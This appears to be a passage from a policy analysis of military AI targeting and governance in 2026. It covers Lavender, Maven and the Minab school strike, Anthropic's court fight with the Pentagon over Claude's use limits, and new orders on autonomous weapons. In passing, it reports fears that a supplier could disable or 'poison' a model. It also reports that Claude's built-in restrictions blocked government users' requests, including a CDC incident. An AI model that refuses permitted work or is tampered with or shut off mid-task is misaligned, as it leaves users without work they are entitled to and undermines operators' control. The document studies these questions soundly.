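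The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose or vet targets, according to Country News. Abraham had only six sources, but the two investigations agree closely on the limit for junior militants. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently acted within the law.

Much less is public about what ministers decided. Defence Minister Yoav Gallant told troops on 10 October that he had "released all restraints", a statement the International Court of Justice quoted in its January 2024 order. He plainly wanted a harsher campaign, but neither investigation appears to have established whether anyone told him or the cabinet about the limit of 20, Lavender's scores or the 20-second checks.

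The higher limit on civilian deaths was policy, at least for the army, because its leaders put it in an order. The choice of whom to track looks more like drift. One of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered it a serious decision, and said such decisions "were not made at high levels". He resembles the commander in the earlier example who lowered a weapon's threshold, except that the source's superiors were pressing for more targets and would probably have approved.

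Ministers may have preferred not to ask about civilian harm. According to the Times, the army ignored warnings about its safeguards from its own ranks and from senior American officers, and routinely failed to review the harm to civilians after strikes. A minister who asked for those reviews would have discovered how few there were, but there is no public evidence that any minister did.

### Maven and the tempo of the Iran campaign

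The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. According to Democracy Now!, Google, an early partner, withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over. In February 2024, the technology chief of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first time the US military had publicly linked such software to particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

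By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had expanded well beyond analysing video to combine radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, explained that Maven also identified the unit best placed to hit a target and proposed the direction of attack and the munition. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of a contract dispute with the Pentagon, was used with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

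American forces used AI to help pick thousands of targets, The Decoder reports. Staff could plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cut hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, predicted that the campaign would be remembered as the first large combat operation really driven by such technology. He has an obvious interest in that view, though the military also promoted its use of AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News.

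### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A White House spokesperson responded by accusing the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

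The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, and walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the compound. According to a Bloomberg investigation recounted in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), at least some American analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. Bloomberg's sources were people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

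Those sources said that Maven used the outdated record and recommended the school as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said he believes a person made the final decision.

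Officials who spoke to the Times in March thought that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Semafor's sources agreed, saying that a reviewer who didn't compare old and new photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Both accounts came months before Bloomberg's, and officials who were still relying on Maven had reason to defend it. But their main point is sound, because people had failed to update the record years earlier.

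Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI also amplifies older failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments, so it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI mistook a school for a base. Minab supports this. An outdated record does harm only when somebody acts on it, and faster software lets a headquarters act on many more records a day, with less time to question each one. A human reviewer who consults the same database provides little protection.

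In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Rebecca Crootof (2026) worries that talk of AI lets the Pentagon escape blame. She compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan that also killed civilians. The first, in 2015, hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people. The second, in 2021, targeted people whom the military had misidentified and killed ten. She is right that the Pentagon was responsible for the database, the software and the staffing.

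### The check that was missing

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to help prevent mistaken attacks on civilians soon after he took office in 2025, according to Michigan Public (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties on civilian harm, as Crow and Warren (2026) recount in a letter to Hegseth.

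Hegseth presumably did not intend to hit a school, and no public evidence suggests that he knew the record was wrong. In that sense, the strike departed from what leaders wanted. But he chose to weaken a check that might have caught the error, and shortly after the war began he criticised "stupid rules of engagement". It would therefore be misleading to describe the loss of that check as unintended drift.

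Congress has struggled to find out more. In March, House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target. *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm* (Office of Congressman Jason Crow, 2026) calls the answer "completely unacceptable". Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, a group of senators sent a letter demanding the full report and a version that could be made public within a week (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

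In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. By late that month, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The official's explanation to CNN may be partly true, since a long chain of errors takes time to trace. But if Bloomberg is right, officials withheld findings that voters could have used in the midterms.

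### Why a recommendation is not an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior review of either the cruise missiles that destroyed the school or the software that recommended the target. The missiles were at most semi-autonomous, and the software was probably not part of a weapon system. Yet the choice of target, which the review is meant to examine, depended partly on software.

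In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out that people still apply the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon only to things like drones and loitering munitions. They would extend it to any software that commands such weapons and can select and engage targets by itself. The question has become more pressing since March 2026, when the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans.

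Their definition would still leave out Lavender, and Maven as the United States reportedly used it in Iran, because it also requires that no human intervene. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has intervened. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and such a hurried approval might not meet that standard, but the requirement applies only to systems the directive covers. A military can therefore keep its software outside the review by having a person give the final approval, however little that person contributes. To cover these systems, the rule would have to apply to software that recommends targets for lethal attack, whoever approves them.

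That would be a large extension, because a headquarters uses many programs that affect its choice of targets, including maps and databases, and senior officials could not review them all. A narrower rule might cover only software that ranks or nominates people and places for attack, which would have included both Lavender and Maven.

### A minimum time to decide

ARI, an American policy group, proposes that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react quickly. ARI argues that an operator without a few seconds to think will approve attacks automatically, and that a legal minimum would make human approval the norm and full autonomy the exception.

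The military objections are strongest in air defence. A Patriot crew with about a minute to stop one incoming missile could spare five seconds, but a crew that took five seconds over each of 12 missiles in turn would use up the whole minute. ARI's exemption covers this case. It works less well for an attack drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, because no operator can approve anything, however long the delay. ARI concedes that this is the best operational case for autonomy, and also the one in which nobody can stop a mistake. For such drones, the rule would depend on the waiver, which would go to commanders who want to use the weapon.

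Bondar and Mande make a broader objection, that humans cannot keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions in a war of many drones. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using autonomous systems in Ukraine. Speed is an advantage against a mobile missile launcher that may drive away, but it is a poor reason to hurry over a building that has stood in the same place for years. If a headquarters had 1,000 fixed sites to check before a planned attack, ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours. Twenty-one people could do that in one eight-hour shift, and a government that has spent weeks preparing for war can usually assign that many.

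A five-second delay would not have helped in Gaza, where the reported check already lasted 20 seconds, or with the Patriot crews, who had up to a minute and still showed automation bias. The proposal is also meant for autonomous engagements, so it might not apply to a list of recommended targets. Even a long delay would not have prevented the strike on the school if the reviewer had spent it rereading the same outdated record.

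A minimum review time would be easy to monitor, however, because the software can record when an officer opened a recommendation and when he approved it. An inspector who found thousands of approvals at 20 seconds each could see a problem without understanding the algorithm. Officers could defeat the rule by opening a batch of names and waiting, so it would work better if they also had to record what they had checked, such as the date of the latest image and a source outside the targeting database. Software could do some of this checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing target data with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a human.

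## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: a supplier that set limits on use

On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out, so its staff still had Claude when the war began. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. After the order, Anthropic sued, and the government had to produce emails and memorandums that the public seldom sees. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

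### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk while they were in force, and it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance during that time, after 18 months of vetting.

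In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the order implied the department was reassessing its own earlier restraints.

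Six days before Hegseth's order, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic, later said that an Anthropic executive had questioned this use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor. The press identified the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software.

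There is little evidence for that fear. Lin found nothing showing whether the executive's concern was technical, moral or legal, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to the use, and Michael wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" it. So both sides agreed about what the terms allowed, although an official who heard the question during an operation might still have worried about the next operation.

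Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

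Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump announced his ban the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth followed with an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this part of the order. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here".

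The court record shows little of what other suppliers accepted. Hegseth's January order applied to their contracts too, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the ban. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei wrote that a "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on was "safety theater". The memo suggests that OpenAI's deal included a safeguard, but it is poor evidence of how well the safeguard worked, because Amodei was an angry competitor writing to his own staff.

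### Who decides on lawful uses

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elected Trump, and Congress writes the laws that limit him, but nobody elected Amodei. Congress could ban autonomous weapons but has not. A company that adds its own prohibitions is in effect making military policy. Feaver held that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong even when generals disagree. Generals have sworn an oath and spent their careers studying war, so it is hard to see why a software company should have more say than they do.

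The Pentagon also had practical objections. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them "in real time" for an exception to either limit. No commander could work that way during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. The wording of the limit on "lethal autonomous warfare" could add to that uncertainty, because the term is not a category in Directive 3000.09 and an officer might reasonably wonder whether it covered a supervised defensive system such as Patriot.

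Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and based its argument about weapons on Claude's reliability. Amodei said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones. He told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a developer is well placed to know because it trains and tests the models. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the limits were unacceptable.

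An engine maker can specify a maximum temperature without usurping the air force's authority, because the air force can still decide to exceed it in an emergency. Anthropic wanted a prohibition and, if Michael's account is right, wanted to grant the exceptions itself. Its expertise is a much better reason for it to warn the military than for it to have that control.

The limit on surveillance depends less on expertise. Anthropic made one technical point, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It mainly argued, though, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Many lawyers and legislators would agree, but building language models gives a company no special knowledge of what the law should be.

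The weapons dispute was over permission for a use that may not have been happening. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon. Officials could fairly argue that the testing required by Directive 3000.09 would show whether Claude was reliable, but that depends on how good the tests are.

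### What Anthropic could see

Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can see almost nothing of what the model does. The company cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the scoring cannot block anything. The two limits existed only in the contract. Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut.

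Anthropic therefore could not detect a breach from the software itself. It must have learned about the Venezuela operation from someone else, such as a contractor or a reporter. Its contract resembled Eisenhower's letters to his commanders, which set limits but gave him no way to check whether anyone followed them.

Before delivery, Anthropic knows much more about a model than the Pentagon does. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Before approving each new version, testers from the Pentagon and its cloud providers give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people and other models. They cannot find out how the model will behave simply by reading it. Justice Department lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" when they defended the designation, according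 to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The government changed its account of the danger as these facts emerged. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk that a hostile company could "poison" new versions in training. Such poisoning is at least technically possible, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and Lin observed that many software suppliers could hide something in an update.

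### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the two designations went to different courts. Lin struck down the first in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second a month later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
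| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Also extracting data and otherwise manipulating a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late, so unconstitutional | Adequate in the circumstances |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

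The difference in wording explains much of the split. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could not avoid this by keeping an old version, because it could not use AI "trapped in amber". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that Katsas was also troubled by the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

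He pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked more than once. The incident that government lawyers cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's refusals can get in a user's way, but it does not suggest that the company planned to sabotage anyone.

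Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words like "sabotage" and so should mean something deceptive. She did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading is plausible, but it could also reach whichever supplier replaces Anthropic, because every company that trains an AI model shapes what the model will do.

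The two courts also disagreed about motive, which is partly a question of fact. Anthropic refused the contract term and publicised its refusal in the same week, so timing alone cannot show which of the two prompted the designation. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation favours Lin's account of the motive. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is a complaint about speech more than about contract terms.

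The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in procurement during a war. According to MeriTalk, contractors therefore could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and Anthropic could still sell to other agencies. Lin's injunction against the wider ban stayed in force throughout.

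On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

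It is less clear whether Anthropic has lost its contracts. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline of about 1 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers argued to Lin over the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

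### A warning and a veto

In the terms of delegation theory, the Pentagon was the principal and Anthropic was an agent with private knowledge. Agents usually exploit such knowledge by keeping quiet, but Anthropic told the Pentagon what it would not do and why, and then told the newspapers. Hegseth heard the reasons for the limits, understood the limits and openly rejected them, so the outcome, whatever its other faults, was not drift.

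A supplier can give valuable warnings because it knows about faults that officers and legislators cannot see for themselves, but it also has its own interests. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company and was preparing to offer shares to the public, so a principled refusal might have been good for business. But it also estimated that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A company that accepts such a risk probably believes its own warning, though the warning could still be wrong. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which judges are poorly placed to assess.

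Punishing one supplier for speaking up also makes other suppliers' silence weaker evidence that their models are sound. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's model has a serious fault that only the company knows about, and that companies without a fault never complain. If companies that know of a fault speak up 80 per cent of the time, silence lowers the chance of a fault to about 17 per cent. If fear of losing the government's business means that only 10 per cent speak up, silence lowers it only to about 47 per cent. Hegseth therefore should not have taken much comfort from other vendors' silence once he had threatened the one that spoke. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology.

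Hegseth exaggerated when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, because the company could not enforce its limits on a model that the Pentagon was already running. Anthropic could, however, train future versions to refuse certain tasks, or decline to supply them at all. That power could grow considerably if the armed forces came to depend on one company's model. The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to avoid such dependence, and Lin agreed that it was free to buy from another supplier. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Claude out of contractors' products. The appeals court accepted that checking every contractor's use would be slow and uncertain, but Lin found that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem.

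A contract could require a supplier to tell the Pentagon's testers about every serious failure it knows of, without giving the supplier any say over operations. It could also require a named official to sign any decision to go ahead despite such a failure. That official would be answerable for the decision, as under the directive's senior review. Several senators have responded to the dispute with bills that would regulate the military's use of AI directly.

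### Competence against control

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a theory of why governments handle such companies so inconsistently. A government wants highly competent experts, but they are hard to control, and tight control drives them away or hampers their work. The government particularly fears that a company will put in too little effort, or will develop or use technology in ways the government does not want.

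The theory distinguishes four ways for a government to exercise control. It can pool its resources with companies, encourage them to follow voluntary guidelines, build its own expertise so that it needs them less, or impose binding rules backed by monitoring and penalties. Under the theory, the government prefers to leave companies alone when technology is changing fast, because officials cannot keep up, and to take charge when rivalry with other powers is intense.

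| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | Collaborative capacity-building | Centralised capacity-building |
| Strong technological change | Soft regulation | Hard regulation |

Johansen and Kruck trace how the United States has managed private experts on autonomous weapons over several decades. They find that policy began with collaboration, moved to soft regulation, then to attempts to build expertise inside the government, and finally to hard regulation. Bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit, founded in 2015, survived these changes. Theories that predict a country will settle on one approach, whether state-led or market-led, have trouble explaining this history. Johansen and Kruck expect no approach to last, because each gives up something the government will later want.

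The theory appeared in October 2025, before the quarrel with Anthropic became public, so the case is a fair test of it. AI was changing quickly and rivalry with China was intense, conditions in which the theory predicts hard regulation. A compulsory contract term, with exclusion as the penalty for refusal, fits that prediction well. So does the resulting loss of capability, since the Pentagon ordered the removal of a model whose abilities Hegseth had just praised. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

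The theory fits less well in other respects. It treats private experts largely as a group, but the Pentagon had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, and suppliers are much easier to control when they can be replaced. Johansen and Kruck also argue that their two drivers explain American policy better than domestic politics does. But Lin concluded that the government had acted to make an example of a critic, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more here. The prediction may therefore have come true partly for a reason outside the theory.

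Johansen and Kruck use "control" narrowly, to mean the state's control over companies. By that measure, the Pentagon's control increased. But the rule it imposed removed restrictions on how the military could use the technology without replacing them. Even if suppliers comply fully, a defence secretary may still not know what their models will do in a weapon.

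## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the new Autonomous Warfare Command

On 5 June 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits were still before the courts, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), an order on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. By mid-November Hegseth had also put most drone programmes under one official, announced a new command for autonomous warfare, and told officials to record slow approvals of counter-drone equipment as a risk.

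### What NSPM-11 orders

The memorandum has four aims. "Adoption" means giving staff the most advanced AI models "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment. "Adaptation" means drawing on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers. "Assurance" requires AI to be reliable and controllable, so that people can monitor and correct it. "Accountability" rules out using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying those limits.

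The passage on assurance also supports the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum is meant to manage the government's dependence on technology it doesn't own.

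As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 has no such limits on waivers of the senior review. The executive branch's rules are therefore stricter about keeping a software supplier that repeatedly acts against the policy than about fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review.

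Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it, including the rules on the inventories that Patel wanted agencies to summarise for the public. A replacement policy with its own reporting requirements was due within 90 days, as was a classified annex. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

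### The overdue update

The new directive was due on 3 September, but as of 5 December 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it. The department may be late, or it may have issued the directive without publishing it, although it published the 2012 and 2023 versions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the definitions, approvals or waivers have changed.

NSPM-11 gives few clues about what will change. The update must "respect the chain of command" and be consistent with all four aims. Officials can cite the language on barriers to argue for a shorter review, or the language on reliability to argue for tougher tests. The update's exact wording would matter a great deal, as the 2023 change to waiver requests showed.

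Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue that the memorandum supports covering targeting software, because it requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not only the munitions they direct. An article in Just Security argues for clarifying the existing categories instead, because democratic oversight needs legislators, companies and voters to mean the same thing by the same words. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a rewrite because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Commanders have a strong motive to reject weapons that might hit their own troops, but a weaker one when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

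An annual review is a sensible response to fast-moving technology. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it. But developing a weapon can take several years, so a programme might begin under one version of the directive and reach the troops three versions later. Each review also gives an office that dislikes a requirement another chance to remove it. If the Pentagon stops publishing the text, Congress could be debating rules that no longer apply.

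### Senator Gallego's questions

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June and asked for answers by 26 June. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, he wanted to know:

- how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops;
- whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that enemies would cause accidents on purpose;
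- what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces;
- whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory;
- how many people the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, had assigned to reducing civilian harm.

The question about deliberate accidents raises a danger that most people in the debate overlook. An enemy that learned how to fool a hastily fielded drone might make it attack a village near an American base. The host government might then close the base or its airspace, which the enemy could not have achieved by attacking the base directly. Gallego warned in the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, that reducing safeguards would make such incidents more likely. Officials in a rushed programme might be tempted to shorten the directive's tests against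 enemy interference.

The question about staff was also justified. The autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS. The request was about 240 times the starting amount, and it came from a department that had been cutting its civilian-harm staff.

Gallego had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after he wrote, though the deadline had not yet passed.

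### One official for drones

On 29 June Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the deputy secretary. The post covers smaller drones, most uncrewed vessels, ground robots, counter-drone equipment and the software for autonomy and swarming. It does not cover the Pentagon's existing major acquisition programmes. Under the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the manager:

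- decides when a programme may move to its next stage;
- sets the standards for certifying that a system is safe;
- oversees operational tests and decides when a system is ready for mass production;
- decides what information about the systems is classified;
- leads the Pentagon's dealings with Congress about them.

There is a good argument for giving one person so much authority. Before the Patriot shootdowns, nobody put together the warnings that testers and crews already had, and a single manager could have done so. The new manager can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows, and must give the deputy secretary a monthly progress report and a quarterly briefing that covers test results. The deputy secretary also has one person to contact if something goes wrong with a drone.

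But the same person is also responsible for delivering the drones, and Hegseth's memorandum states that "speed of execution is paramount". A manager who needs thousands of drones by a certain date will be judging whether they are safe, overseeing their tests and deciding how much of the results to keep secret. In delegation theory, this means the agent has taken over much of the principal's monitoring. An honest manager might handle this well, but the deputy secretary would have trouble telling whether the manager's reports were honest or too optimistic.

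The memorandum leaves the senior review of autonomous weapons in place but may weaken enforcement of the requirement that offices document their exemptions. The under secretary for acquisition, who must enforce that requirement, now ranks below the portfolio manager on drone purchases and must "support" him. A new executive board includes every official who votes in the senior review except the under secretary for policy, though the deputy secretary, who chairs the board, can add members. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy but must now coordinate anything concerning drones with the portfolio manager.

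### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico. In the American system, the services recruit, train and equip troops, and combatant commands lead them in operations. The new command would do some of both. A four-star officer would run it, and it would have "service-like authorities", including some power to buy its own equipment. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component command.

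The team designing the command, Project Agincourt, reports directly to Hegseth. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. On 30 November they sent Pentagon leaders a one-page memo of deadlines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) made the memo public.

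| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to set up careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's purchasing and service-like powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. But West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The word "available" limits this to powers Hegseth already has. He can't give the command powers that only Congress can grant, or money that Congress has not appropriated. Still, the June memorandum shows how much he can rearrange without a vote. Members of Congress who object to the command's design will be negotiating with officials who have planned how to proceed without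 legislation.

Hegseth also wants to move "decisions and dollars" closer to front-line units, as Vincent describes the plan, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt drones quickly. He cites Ukraine, where adapting fast has mattered more than any one type of drone. That is probably the right lesson about how to win, but it is in tension with a single chain of control. A unit that can change its drones' software within days to counter a new jammer can loosen a target threshold just as quickly, and the portfolio manager in Washington might not hear about it until the next quarterly briefing, if at all.

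### The "risk of inaction"

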